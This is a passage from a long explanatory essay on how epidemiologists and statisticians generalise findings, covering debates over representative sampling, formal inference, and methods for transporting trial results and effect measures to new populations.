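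In a country of 100 million adults, a correlation of 0.01 would make the same survey's estimate about 65 points too high. Random sampling makes ρ smaller as the population grows, which keeps the error small in a large country. Other ways of recruiting people may not reduce ρ in this way. An assumption about ρ is therefore an assumption about who turned up, which the department could investigate by following up some of the people who didn't.

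The reply has limits. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so some balls in the urn have outcomes nobody will see. The check also comes after the lender has made the loans, and passing it one year supports the next year's predictions only with another assumption. Researchers who believe a true distribution exists can also compare their predictions with new data. The main advantage of the urn is that researchers have to say which people and years it contains.

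### Where a distribution does no harm

Höltgen and Williamson accept data-generating distributions for gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators, computer programs that produce numbers with no apparent pattern. They think many languages may also be stable enough to have one, though they mention dialects as a possible difficulty. Spiegelhalter, in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), adds large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes, which would cover Mendel's peas.

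Someone who accepts random number generators can also accept probabilities for random samples. If a health department uses a generator to choose whom to examine, every possible sample is equally likely for all practical purposes, so if most possible samples match the population, the one it is about to draw probably will too. But no random process determines which cases fall in the past and which in the future, so this argument doesn't support inferences from past cases to future ones.

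In cases between roulette and loan defaults, the harm done by assuming a true distribution depends on how the assumption is used. Spiegelhalter's example is a British trial that randomly assigned more than 6,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 to receive either the steroid dexamethasone or usual care alone. The standard analysis assumed that every patient in a group had the same chance of surviving for 28 days, which is obviously false. But the benefit for patients on ventilators was so large that allowing their chances to vary would hardly have changed the conclusion, and the drug went on to save hundreds of thousands of lives.

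Decisions about individuals are riskier. Höltgen and Williamson quote a claim that the predictions of an algorithm for allocating job training follow "the real chances on the labour market" as closely as possible. If no true probability of finding work exists for an individual job seeker, a low average error does not show that the prediction for that person is correct. The agency then has to justify the characteristics and years of data it chose, and can't defend them by calling the algorithm objective.

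They also think believing in true individual risks makes people expect too much from targeting individuals. A program in Wisconsin used machine learning to identify students at risk of dropping out of high school, and a study of it concluded that overcoming differences between school districts would do more good than identifying students within a school. But a researcher who believes in true probabilities could reach the same conclusion by finding that a student's risk depends mostly on the district.

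## The view that scientific generalisation is not statistical

Höltgen and Williamson don't assume a hidden distribution, but they still treat generalizing as going from some cases to a larger collection that contains them. Many epidemiologists think scientists generalize differently. Someone who times a falling ball doesn't choose it at random from all the balls in the world, and the law of falling bodies isn't a claim about the average ball. On this view, a study of people can also support a general law, even if those people aren't typical of anyone else.

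Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, apply this view to medical research. They accept that opinion polls and public health surveys may need a *representative* sample, one that reproduces the make-up of some population, but deny that representativeness is a reasonable aim for a scientific study. They point out that immunologists deliberately choose very unrepresentative hamsters. They contrast this with the U.S. National Children's Study, a plan to follow American children from before birth. Two of its advisers resigned when a design change threatened the sample's representativeness.

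Random sampling helps a health department estimate that 30% of a region's adults have high blood pressure, which is a claim about one place at one time. The claim that salt raises blood pressure is not limited to a place or time, and Rothman and colleagues want it supported by studies that control confounding skillfully.

The epidemiologist Olli Miettinen had made a similar distinction in his 1985 textbook *Theoretical Epidemiology*. Scientists want to know about an abstract relation, such as how the rate of a disease depends on an exposure. The study experience is evidence about that relation but can't be a sample of it, because a relation has no members to draw from.

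The opposite view is still common. According to *Representation and generalizability in clinical research*, reliable general conclusions depend on samples that represent the people researchers will apply those conclusions to. Since 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has required its grant reviewers to take training that emphasizes this topic.

### Inbred mice and British doctors

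Rothman points out that biologists prefer mice that have nearly identical genes and living conditions and differ only in the treatment they receive. One advantage is that fewer mice are needed. Suppose a blood measurement has a standard deviation of 10 units among mixed mice and 5 among inbred ones. The standard error of a comparison is proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of mice, so inbred mice give the same precision with a quarter of the animals. Restricting a study to similar mice also prevents confounding by the traits they share, because those traits can't differ between the treated and untreated groups.

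Rothman's human example is the study that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began in the 1950s, which compared death rates among male British doctors who smoked different amounts. The doctors were unlike the world's smokers in sex, ethnicity, social class and nationality, but scientists applied the findings very widely. Restricting the study to doctors helped because a difference in occupation could not explain why the smokers died more often, whereas in a random sample of British men the smokers might also have had dirtier jobs.

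Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, adds that doctors routinely choose treatments based on trials done in other countries, on patients who fell ill many years earlier. Geneticists apply what they learn from fruit flies to humans. Elwood argues that in both cases the relationship found in the study carries over, although the individuals studied are not representative. Elwood's main point is that internal validity comes first.

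These examples show that a random sample is not necessary for a successful generalization. They are weaker evidence that restricted studies usually generalize, because people remember the successes. Scientists can also be confident about smoking today because studies of many other groups have since found the same harm, evidence that Doll and Hill did not have when they wrote to the doctors.

### When an effect differs between groups

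When there is a real question about whether an effect varies between groups, Rothman recommends including people from each group, in roughly equal numbers or whatever mixture is most efficient, rather than in proportion to their share of the population.

For example, the TREAT trial randomly assigned 4,038 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anemia to the drug darbepoetin alfa or a placebo. Among patients who had never had a stroke, 2% of those on placebo and 4% of those on the drug had one during the trial. Among patients with an earlier stroke, the figures were 4% and 12%. The drug added 2 percentage points of risk in the first group and 8 in the second.

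Suppose that one patient in ten has had a stroke and that a new trial can enroll 4,000 people. A representative trial would include 400 patients with an earlier stroke, and the 6-point gap between the two effects would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the trial instead enrolled 2,000 patients with an earlier stroke and 2,000 without, the standard error would be about 1.4 points.

The balanced trial would give an average effect of 5 points, but the average in the patient population is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8, or 2.6 points. To calculate the second figure from the trial's results, the researcher has to know that one patient in ten has had a stroke. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, therefore think that Rothman and colleagues conflate two purposes. A balanced sample is better for understanding how an effect depends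 on other factors, while a representative sample is better for estimating the effect in a population whose make-up nobody has measured.

The TREAT investigators dismissed the gap because a test for it was not statistically significant. Rothman objects that the test concerned the form of their regression model. The model works with ratios, and on that scale doubling a risk is not very different from tripling it. Whether the drug and an earlier stroke act together to cause strokes, however, is a biological question. Adding the separate risks gives 6%, not the 12% found in patients with both factors, so Rothman attributes half of their risk to the combination.

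In the *International Journal of Epidemiology* debate on the 2013 paper, Richiardi and colleagues supported its main claim but thought it might go too far, since few researchers would study one age group and extrapolate to the rest if they had the resources to include the others. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) replied in *When it comes to scientific inference* that a representative sample was still not the most effective way to study how an effect changes with age. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) defended the same position against Stang and Jöckel in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*.

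### Volunteers are not inbred mice

Elwood's example of a good unrepresentative study is UK Biobank, which has collected detailed health data on 500,000 people, only about 5.5% of those invited. The journal's editors were less comfortable with such studies, because people who choose to join may differ from others in ways that distort comparisons within the study.

Invented numbers can illustrate their argument. Suppose that heavy drinking raises everyone's risk of a stroke by half. People who otherwise live healthily have a 2% risk if they drink moderately and 3% if they drink heavily. For everyone else, the risks are 6% and 9%. If half of each drinking group otherwise lives healthily, the true averages are 4% for moderate drinkers and 6% for heavy drinkers.

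Now suppose that both healthy and unhealthy moderate drinkers volunteer for a study, but only healthy heavy drinkers do. The study finds a 4% risk among moderate drinkers and 3% among heavy drinkers, so heavy drinking seems protective. Something like this may explain a 1997 result from a large group of American Cancer Society volunteers, in which heavy drinkers had a lower risk of stroke. The result was surprising because alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of strokes.

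If the researchers had restricted the study to people who live healthily, they would have found 2% and 3%, which give the correct ratio. The error comes from selection that works differently in the two groups being compared. The hamster argument supports using groups that a scientist has deliberately made alike, so it gives little support for using groups made up of whoever agreed to come.

Random sampling has practical problems, however. Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, note that more and more people refuse to take part in research, so even a study that begins with a random list ends up with volunteers. They add that a more representative group may be harder to keep in a study for years, and that losing participants is often the more serious threat to its comparisons. They would choose people who differ clearly in their exposure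 and are likely to stay.

### One law, many rates

Nohr and Olsen agree with Rothman that epidemiologists are looking for general laws, but they explain why the *size* of an effect need not be general. They use a model in which a disease occurs when one person has a complete set of causes. An exposure may be one of these causes, and it then harms only people who have the others.

Suppose a chemical causes a disease in everyone who carries a certain gene and in nobody else, while other causes give the disease to 1% of all people. In a country where 2% of people carry the gene, about 3% of those exposed to the chemical become ill, three times the usual rate. Where 20% carry it, about 21% of exposed people become ill, 21 times the usual rate. The same causal law holds in both countries. A restricted study that happened to enroll no carriers would show no effect.

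To estimate an effect for a particular population, Nohr and Olsen would take a random sample of it, because scientists know only some of the causes and a random sample reproduces the mix of unknown ones. But that mix changes over time, so representativeness will "always be a historical concept". If the National Children's Study had found that an exposure during pregnancy causes disease in adulthood, the estimate would have described women who were pregnant more than 20 years earlier.

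Rothman's own account of research on hormones after menopause fits this model. Large non-randomized studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones, but two later randomized trials found either no association or more heart disease. Many people concluded the earlier studies were wrong. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the data, counting only women who had newly started hormones, and found that the effects varied greatly with age and time since menopause. Differences in these two factors could explain the whole disagreement between the studies and the trials.

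This supports Rothman's view that science should aim at a statement about how hormones work, including how their effect depends on age. It also shows the risk of making such a statement too early, because anyone who generalized from one of these groups of women would have been wrong about the other, however good the study was.

### What "representative" could mean

Part of the argument is about what "representative" means. If it means "drawn by simple random sampling", a study of hamsters can never be representative of people, nor can a trial of today's patients be representative of next year's. But *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* describes random sampling as neither necessary nor sufficient for a study's findings to apply to a target population.

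A looser definition, from a dictionary of epidemiology that Alexander cites, requires only that the sample be typical "in respect of certain characteristics, however chosen". Sikorski and colleagues complain that definitions based on similarity don't specify which characteristics matter. In 2023, Rudolph and colleagues proposed calling a sample representative if its results generalize to a well-defined target population. Sikorski and colleagues think this captures the purpose of such samples but doesn't help anyone find one.

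Their own definition is causal. A sample is representative for the effect of C on E if it meets two conditions:

- C affects E through the same causal steps, and with the same strength at each step, in the sample and in the target population.
- Other factors that act directly on E, or on any step between C and E, are distributed in the same way in both.

Efavirenz, an HIV drug that American regulators approved in 1998 after tests in the United States, meets the first condition for patients in Zimbabwe but fails the second. The body breaks the drug down in the same way everywhere, but a mutation that slows this process is much more common in Zimbabwe, so the American results did not represent the drug's side effects there. Adjusting the dose may correct for this. A difference in eye color between the two countries would not affect the result.

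Failures of the first condition are harder to fix. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks similar whichever bacterium causes it, but different bacteria respond differently to a class of drugs that researchers hoped would save patients. Results from patients with one infection may therefore be of little help in predicting how patients with another will respond.

On this definition, a sample can be representative for one question and not for another. Sikorski and colleagues think that a worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, probably represents humans well enough for research on alcohol, though not for research on adapting to cold. Their definition makes Rothman's position easier to defend, because the doctors in Doll and Hill's study could be representative with respect to smoking and cancer without resembling smokers in general. But researchers must know a good deal about the causes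 at work in both populations before they can apply the definition, and Sikorski and colleagues accept that it is very hard to be certain about this.

### Informed guesses

Rothman holds that scientists generalize by making "informed guesses" from the secure basis of a valid study. This probably describes what scientists do accurately, but it gives no standard for a good guess. Two scientists with the same results can guess differently, and Rothman offers no way to calculate which of them is overconfident. Advocates of random sampling can at least calculate how often their method will miss by a given amount.

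Some guesses are better informed than others. Suppose scientists test penicillin on guinea pigs to find out whether it would be safe for an endangered species of bat. Sikorski and colleagues point out that guinea pigs have gut bacteria unlike those of most mammals, and that these bacteria influence what penicillin does. Knowing this gives the scientists a specific reason to distrust the generalization to bats, which they could otherwise make with complete confidence.

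Testing a hypothesis also doesn't require a random sample of humanity, only a population in which the hypothesis makes a clear prediction. Schooling and Jones (2014), in *Is representativeness the right question?*, mention the hypothesis that low birthweight plays a major role in causing heart disease. Some populations have low birthweights and also low rates of heart disease, which counts against it. Schooling and Jones still want regular representative surveys for tasks such as predicting who will die of heart disease, where a formula can be useful without being a law of nature. European doctors use a formula that has one version for high-risk countries and another for low-risk ones, and countries can move from one list to the other.

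### Significant sameness

Other critics of statistical inference look for generality by repeating studies. The business researchers Hubbard and Lindsay proposed in 2013 that scientists look for *significant sameness* across many studies instead of a *significant difference* in one. Researchers would first establish that a result recurs, then find out where it stops recurring, and only then build a theory to explain it. They could still compare confidence intervals to judge whether a new study agrees with earlier ones.

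The antidepressant study that Amrhein and colleagues criticized, for example, reported that it conflicted with earlier studies. Someone looking for sameness would instead have reported that it agreed with them.

Repetition also helps scientists interpret an odd result. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, people randomly assigned to a program that urged them to stop smoking developed more lung cancer than the other participants. Rothman notes that this did not overturn the many studies showing that smoking causes lung cancer. Scientists concluded that something had gone wrong with the trial, although it was the only one of these studies that was randomized.

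Overlap between confidence intervals is a crude test of whether two studies agree. If the studies have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap unless the estimates are more than 3.92 standard errors apart. Two studies of the same quantity would differ by that much only about once in 180 pairs, so overlapping intervals can hide a real disagreement. Small studies have wide intervals, so they will seem to agree with almost any result.

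A more serious problem is that studies can agree because they share a mistake. Studies at different times and places repeatedly found less heart disease among people with more vitamin C in their blood, and their estimates were precise. Then the Heart Protection Study randomly assigned antioxidant vitamins or a placebo to 20,536 people at high risk, and found no strong evidence that the vitamins reduced heart disease. People with more vitamin C had probably been better off and healthier in many ways throughout their lives. More studies of the same kind would have repeated the mistake, so agreement is better evidence when the studies have different weaknesses.

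### Looking for patterns and testing them

The statistician Christopher Tong objects to formal inference for another reason. In a 2019 paper he wrote that formal inference "should play no role in most scientific research", because most research is exploratory. Researchers look at the data, discard some records, try several variables and settle on a model that fits. The usual formulas assume that the researcher chose the model before seeing the data.

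Suppose a researcher tests 20 variables, none of which is actually related to the outcome, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. If the researcher then reports only that variable and its P value, readers can't tell that 19 others were tested. An honest researcher can make the same error by choosing which test to run after looking at a graph. Tong recommends exploring freely and then testing the final model on new data.

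In *Don't divorce statistical inference from "statistical thinking"* (2024), an exchange with Tong, the philosopher of science Mayo replies that formal methods are deliberate idealizations that teach scientists where their intuitions about chance go wrong. The calculation above is itself formal statistics. The statistician George Box made a related point in 1983, that people can see a pattern in almost any data and need significance tests as a check. Mayo also thinks Tong asks too much of corrections for selective testing when he rejects them because they don't guarantee reliable inference. One reviewer of Tong's paper had asked whether having no measure of uncertainty is really better than having an imperfect one.

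The corrections work well if the researcher knows how many tests there were. Testing each of the 20 variables at the 0.25% level brings the chance of at least one false alarm back to about 5%. The corrections work badly if nobody counted the choices, as when a researcher glances at ten graphs and pursues one. Mayo's argument is therefore strongest for planned sets of tests, and Tong's for the informal stage before them. Rothman also objects that the corrections make real associations easier to miss, which he thinks is the bigger danger in a field where most of the tested associations are real.

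Tong and Mayo disagree less than their exchange suggests. Tong uses "statistical inference" to mean estimating or testing the parameters of a statistical model, whereas Mayo uses it for any use of data to solve a statistical problem. Tong approves of formal inference in late-stage drug trials, where researchers fix the whole analysis in advance, and in particle physics, which has similar rules. In the exchange he said he should have written that statistical inference doesn't always enable bad science, "just most of the time". Mayo objects even to that, because she doesn't think a method is at fault when people misuse it.

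Miodrag Lovric, another statistician, takes Mayo's side in a comment on the exchange. Radford University's *Unveiling the Integral Role of Statistical Inference in Scientific Advancements* summarizes a longer defense, which includes a thought experiment about a world without statistical inference, where science is chaotic and nobody can reproduce results. The history of science makes this hard to believe. Tong's examples include Einstein, who took the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts from Max Planck's work on the radiation of hot objects and used it to explain why light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein generalized from one kind of experiment to a very different one without a significance test. Lovric's stronger example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists could detect only by separating a faint signal from noise. But Tong accepts formal inference in this case.

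### Rules for deciding

Even if scientific generalisation is not statistical, fields may have another reason to insist on statistical tests. Recht, a computer scientist, argues in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025) that the tests are mainly regulations, which determine which drugs companies may sell, which software features go live and which papers journals publish. Recht calls a rule that people agree on before collecting data *ex ante policy*, and distinguishes it from *ex post inference*, which is drawing conclusions about the world from data already in hand.

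For a randomized trial with *n* patients, the rule can be very simple. Approve the treatment if the correlation between receiving it and doing well is at least

*t* / √*n*

where *t* is a number that everyone has agreed on, such as 1.96. In Greenland's lidocaine trial, with 1,000 patients and death rates of 6% and 14%, the bar is 0.062 and the correlation between getting the drug and surviving is 0.133. The drug passes. Recht thinks that arguments over the exact value of *t* are mostly a waste of time, and that 2 would do as well.

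A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of clearing the bar for significance in one trial. American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which companies and the Food and Drug Administration have taken to mean two significant trials. If a company runs exactly two, a useless drug passes both about once in 1,600 times. This figure is how often the rule passes a useless drug, not the probability that a particular approved drug is useless. If companies tested only useless drugs, for example, every approved drug would be useless.

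Hill, who worked on the study of British doctors, also designed the first randomized clinical trial, in 1946, and advised regulators on how to run such trials. Recht observes that when Hill wrote for doctors, he hardly ever mentioned P values and presented randomization as a protection against bias. This fits Recht's view that scientific inference is "rarely numerical and always cultural and heuristic".

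Recht goes further and claims that medicine and social science "are not interested in discovering causation", only in finding evidence to justify policies. That is hard to accept. Doll and Hill's finding mattered because smoking causes lung cancer, and without believing this, a government would have had no reason to expect that discouraging smoking would reduce deaths. A drug regulator also needs to believe that a drug will work in patients outside the trial, and the approval rule doesn't establish that.

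Recht's answer to bad rules is that people can change them. For example, a regulator that sees approved drugs failing can demand stronger evidence in future. But it first has to work out from patients' records that the drugs are failing and why. This is ex post inference, and Recht holds that no theorem guarantees that such inferences are correct.

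## The view that results extend to other populations under stated assumptions

Rothman's informed guesses about where a finding applies come with no estimate of their error. Since about 2010, a group of statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists has tried to replace these guesses with calculations based on stated assumptions. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, point out that doctors and policymakers cannot easily apply informal judgments to the population they care about, or find out how well such judgments perform.

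An influential early example is a 2010 paper by the epidemiologist Stephen Cole and the statistician Elizabeth Stuart. A trial had randomly assigned 1,156 American adults with HIV to a strong combination of drugs or a largely ineffective one. Cole and Stuart calculated that the strong combination would also have helped the Americans infected with HIV in 2006, who were a different mix of people, but somewhat less than it helped the trial's participants.

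### Reweighting a trial

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by 2 percentage points in young people and by 10 points in old people. A trial in which 80% of the participants are young will find an average effect of

0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−10) = −3.6 points

If only 40% of the target population is young, the average effect there should be

0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−10) = −6.8 points

The drug would do nearly twice as much good in the target population.

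Weighting the participants gives the same answer. A young participant counts as 0.4/0.8, or half a person, and an old one as 0.6/0.2, or three people. With a dozen characteristics instead of one, there are too many groups to handle separately, so researchers pool the trial's records with records from the target population and estimate each person's probability *p* of being in the trial. They weight each participant by (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is large for the kinds of people the trial rarely enrolled.

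The weights make the result less precise. If the trial has 1,000 participants, the 200 old ones now make up 60% of the weighted average, which is about as precise as an ordinary average over 500 people. Extreme weights reduce precision further. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* reweights a trial in which older adults cut back on their blood pressure drugs, to make it resemble ordinary primary care patients. A participant whose estimated probability of being in the trial was one in 1,000 would have counted as roughly 1,000 people. The analysts therefore raised every probability below 1% to 1%, which keeps one patient from dominating the result but makes the reweighted trial a slightly worse match for the target.

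Instead of weighting, researchers can fit a model to the trial data that predicts outcomes from participants' characteristics, then average its predictions over the target population. Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, in which 1,000 of 10,000 people joined a trial and those who would benefit most were more likely to join. The true effect was about 1.7 among participants and 0.9 among everyone else. All the methods corrected for nearly all of this difference, but the standard error was about 0.66 with the more stable kind of weighting and 0.12 with the outcome model. A third approach combines the outcome model with the model used for weighting, and had a standard error of about 0.2. It gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. The simulation favored all the methods, because every model in it had the right form.

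### The two conditions

Let X be the characteristics researchers measured, and let S be 1 for people in the study and 0 for people in the target population. E[… | …] means the average among people who fit the description after the bar. The calculation needs two conditions beyond a sound trial.

- *Exchangeability between study and target*: among people with the same measured characteristics, being in the study does not predict the effect. In symbols, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = 1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = 0].
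- *Positivity*: every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the study. In symbols, Pr(S = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs in the target.

If both hold, the *transport formula* gives the effect in the target population:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 0] = Σ<sub>x</sub> (effect in the trial among people with X = x) × (share of the target with X = x)

Random assignment guarantees neither condition, because both depend on who took part.

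Positivity fails if, for example, a trial admitted nobody over 75 and the target includes people of 80. Researchers must then either exclude people over 75 from the target or argue that age makes no difference after accounting for the other characteristics. They must make the same argument about location when a trial recruited in only a few cities. Positivity is also hard to check when there are many characteristics, because most exact combinations occur once or not at all.

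Exchangeability is the more serious difficulty. Dahabreh and colleagues call it "strong and untestable", and say that researchers have to judge it from knowledge of the subject. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) makes that judgment easier to organize by dividing entry into the trial into stages. For example, doctors may invite patients who live near the hospital, and the patients who accept may be the least afraid of surgery. Researchers can then consider separately whether distance from the hospital and fear of surgery affect the outcome.

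One application of the method uses data from the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which began in the 1970s. Of 2,099 eligible patients with heart disease, 780 agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery plus drugs or to drugs alone, and 1,319 declined. Among trial participants with complete records, surgery lowered the risk of dying within ten years by 3.0 percentage points. Dahabreh and colleagues adjusted for seven characteristics, including age and the number of diseased arteries, and estimated a reduction of about 1.4 points for the patients who declined.

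The estimate fell by half, but the data are not enough to conclude that the two groups really differed. The 95% interval for those who declined runs from a reduction of 7.3 points to an increase of 4.7, and it accounts only for chance. It would be no wider if the patients who declined had differed from the participants in some important way that nobody had measured.

### What a selection diagram shows

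Whether reweighting by a characteristic is correct depends on why two populations differ in it. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a drug trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York City, where people are older on average. If the drug has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, reweighting by age is correct. With the figures above, the effect would be −3.6 points in Los Angeles and −6.8 in New York.

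Now suppose the investigators recorded scores on a language test instead of age. The drug's effect is −2 points among low scorers and −10 among high scorers. Language skill does not change how the drug works, but in Los Angeles the low scorers are young and the high scorers old. In New York only 40% of people score low, compared with 80% in Los Angeles. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the average effect there is −6.8 points. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn language skills sooner, the average effect is −3.6, the same as in Los Angeles. The test scores are identical in the two cases, so the investigators cannot tell from them which answer is right.

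Pearl and Bareinboim therefore want researchers to draw what they believe causes the difference. An ordinary causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the age example, one arrow runs from age to heart attacks and another from the drug to heart attacks. A *selection diagram* adds square nodes, each pointing to something that may arise differently in the two populations. The age example has one square, which points to age. With the language test, the square points to age if New Yorkers are older, and to the test score if they are no older but learn faster.

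Researchers assume that any variable without a square works the same way in both cities. If they draw no square pointing to heart attacks, they assume that people of the same age who get the same treatment have the same risk in both cities. Researchers who know nothing about New York would have to draw a square for every variable, and then they could not apply any of the Los Angeles results there.

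Once the diagram is drawn, checking whether the transport formula holds is mechanical. The formula holds for any set of measured characteristics, fixed before treatment, that blocks every route from a square to the outcome. Age does this because the square can affect heart attacks only through age. A square that points only to the treatment does not invalidate the formula. For example, New Yorkers may be more willing than Angelenos to take the drug, but this does not matter when the trial assigned it at random.

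Different diagrams require different formulas. Suppose that a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol, and that the cities differ only in how people's cholesterol responds to it. In the trial, 4% of people on the drug whose cholesterol ended up low had a heart attack, compared with 12% of the others on the drug. In Los Angeles, 75% of those on the drug reached low cholesterol, so their overall risk was 6%. If records show that only 50% of New Yorkers on the drug reach it, the risk with the drug in New York is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12%, or 8%. This works only if nothing else affects both whether New Yorkers take the drug and how high their cholesterol is.

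### Proving that no formula exists

For some diagrams, no formula exists. The proof has the same form as the one about people who refuse a blood pressure examination. It describes two versions of the world that fit the diagram and would produce the same data, but the effect in the target population differs between them.

Suppose a square in the diagram points directly to heart attacks, because New York may differ from Los Angeles in some unknown way that affects them. In the Los Angeles trial, the drug cut the risk from 10% to 5%. In New York, nobody takes the drug yet, and the risk is 30%. The drug might halve the risk there, to 15%, or lower it by 5 points, to 25%. Both possibilities fit all the records from the two cities, so no formula that uses only those records can give the right answer in both cases. Records from a few New Yorkers who took the drug for reasons connected with their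 health would not help, because they would not show what the drug would do for the others.

Pearl and Bareinboim made this kind of argument systematic. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a procedure that finds a transport formula whenever the diagram permits one. If the procedure fails, researchers know that they need a new measurement or assumption, because further analysis of the same information won't help.

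The proof depends on the diagram being correct. The proof also treats every characteristic as a possible effect modifier, which Pearl and Bareinboim call a worst-case analysis. Someone willing to assume that the drug halves everybody's risk could immediately choose between the two New Yorks. Trial reports routinely invite that sort of assumption without drawing attention to it.

### Which number carries over

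Suppose that treatment in a trial lowers the risk of an event from 10% to 5%. The *risk difference* is −5 points and the *risk ratio* is 0.5. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the odds fell from 0.111 to 0.053, an *odds ratio* of 0.47. The *survival ratio* is the proportion of treated people who avoided the event, 95%, divided by the proportion of untreated people who did, 90%, which is 1.056. All four describe the trial correctly, but each gives a different predicted risk under treatment when applied to a population whose untreated risk is 30%.

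| Measure assumed to carry over | Value in the trial | Predicted risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.5 | 15% |
| Odds ratio | 0.47 | about 17% |
| Risk difference | −5 points | 25% |
| Survival ratio | 1.056 | about 26% |

For every 1,000 people treated, the drug prevents 150 events on the first line and about 39 on the last. A doctor who reads that a drug "halves the risk" and applies this to a high-risk patient has chosen the first line, perhaps without noticing. The reweighting example also involved a choice of scale, because it carried over risk differences within each age group. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, therefore asks researchers to state the effect, the target population and the scale on which they compare outcomes.

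Researchers have to choose which effect measure to assume is stable across populations, because several measures can be stable together only in special cases, as Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022) show in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population*. Suppose the risk ratio *r* is the same in two populations whose untreated risks are *p* and *q*. The risk differences are then *p*(*r* − 1) and *q*(*r* − 1), which are equal only if *r* is 1, meaning the treatment has no average effect, or if *p* equals *q*. The same holds within any group of people who share their measured characteristics. Many epidemiologists believe that ratios are more stable across populations than differences, but Dahabreh and colleagues see no logical reason for this to hold in general and recommend deciding case by case.

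### Counting the living or the dead

The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt has tried to find such a reason in biology. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) revives an argument from a 1958 paper of the same title by the Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps. Sheps recommended the risk ratio for treatments that lower a risk and the survival ratio for treatments that raise one.

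Their explanation is that a treatment often works only under a condition that some people meet and others don't. Penicillin given for a throat infection can prevent rheumatic fever, a later complication. Suppose that it works in half of the patients who would otherwise develop the fever, because their bacteria are susceptible to it. In a population where 2% of untreated patients would develop the fever, 1% of treated patients will, and in a population where 6% would, 3% will. The risk ratio is 0.5 in both populations, although their untreated risks differ.

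For harms, by contrast, the survival ratio may stay the same across populations while the risk ratio changes. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a gene that causes a severe allergic reaction to penicillin. In a population where nobody would otherwise have such a reaction, penicillin raises the risk from 0 to 0.1%. In a population where 1% would have one from other causes, it raises the risk from 1% to 1.099%. The survival ratio is 0.999 in both populations, but the risk ratio is infinite in the first and about 1.1 in the second.

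The risk ratio would be the stable measure of harm from allergic reactions to penicillin only if people carried a much stranger type of gene, one that protects them from every allergic reaction as long as they never take penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest that such genes are rare because practically none of our ancestors took penicillin, so a gene that prevented all allergies in people who didn't take it would have spread to everyone long ago. A gene for penicillin allergy would have done its carriers no harm and could have persisted in a few of them.

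The choice between the risk ratio and the survival ratio can matter to a patient. An Israeli study reported that the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. If that risk ratio applies to a patient whose risk is already 1%, perhaps because of another illness, the predicted risk after vaccination is 3.2%, which might be a reason to refuse the vaccine. If the survival ratio from the same study, 0.999973, applies instead, the predicted risk is about 1.003%.

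Huitfeldt and colleagues describe their assumptions as strong. The treatment must never prevent the outcome in some people while causing it in others. The switch must be equally common in both populations, at least among people with the same measured characteristics, and it must be unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. The last assumption could fail for the vaccine if whatever makes a patient prone to myocarditis also makes the heart more sensitive to vaccination. Nohr and Olsen raised the problem of switches that are not equally common with their chemical, which harms only carriers of a certain gene. If 2% of one country and 20% of another carry the gene, the survival ratio is 0.98 in the first and 0.80 in the second, so researchers need to know who carries it.

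The odds ratio is the least suitable measure for extending results to another population. If a switch is equally common in two groups, it is just as common in the two combined, so a measure that depends only on the switch should have the same value in the combined group. But if the risk falls from 10% to 5% in one group and from 30% to 16.9% in another of equal size, the odds ratio is 0.47 in each group and 0.49 in the two combined. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that equally common switches can keep the odds ratio stable only if the treatment has no effect or the untreated risks are also equal, and in those cases every other measure is stable too.

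According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), researchers in fields as different as entomology, psychology and philosophy have independently arrived at the same idea. This suggests that the mechanism is natural to think of, but it is little evidence of how many real treatments follow it. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) finds in simulations that risk ratios carry over well if the analysis allows for differences in the treatment's effect. However, it also cites a 2024 study of published trials in which relative effects often changed with the untreated risk.

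### A test on American smokers

Assumptions about transport are easier to judge when the target population's outcomes have been recorded. Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, had such records for lung cancer screening. The National Lung Screening Trial randomly assigned current and former heavy smokers to three yearly CT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. The target population was all Americans who met the trial's main entry criteria, represented by 951 people interviewed in 2005 for a national health survey. CT screening was not yet generally available to them.

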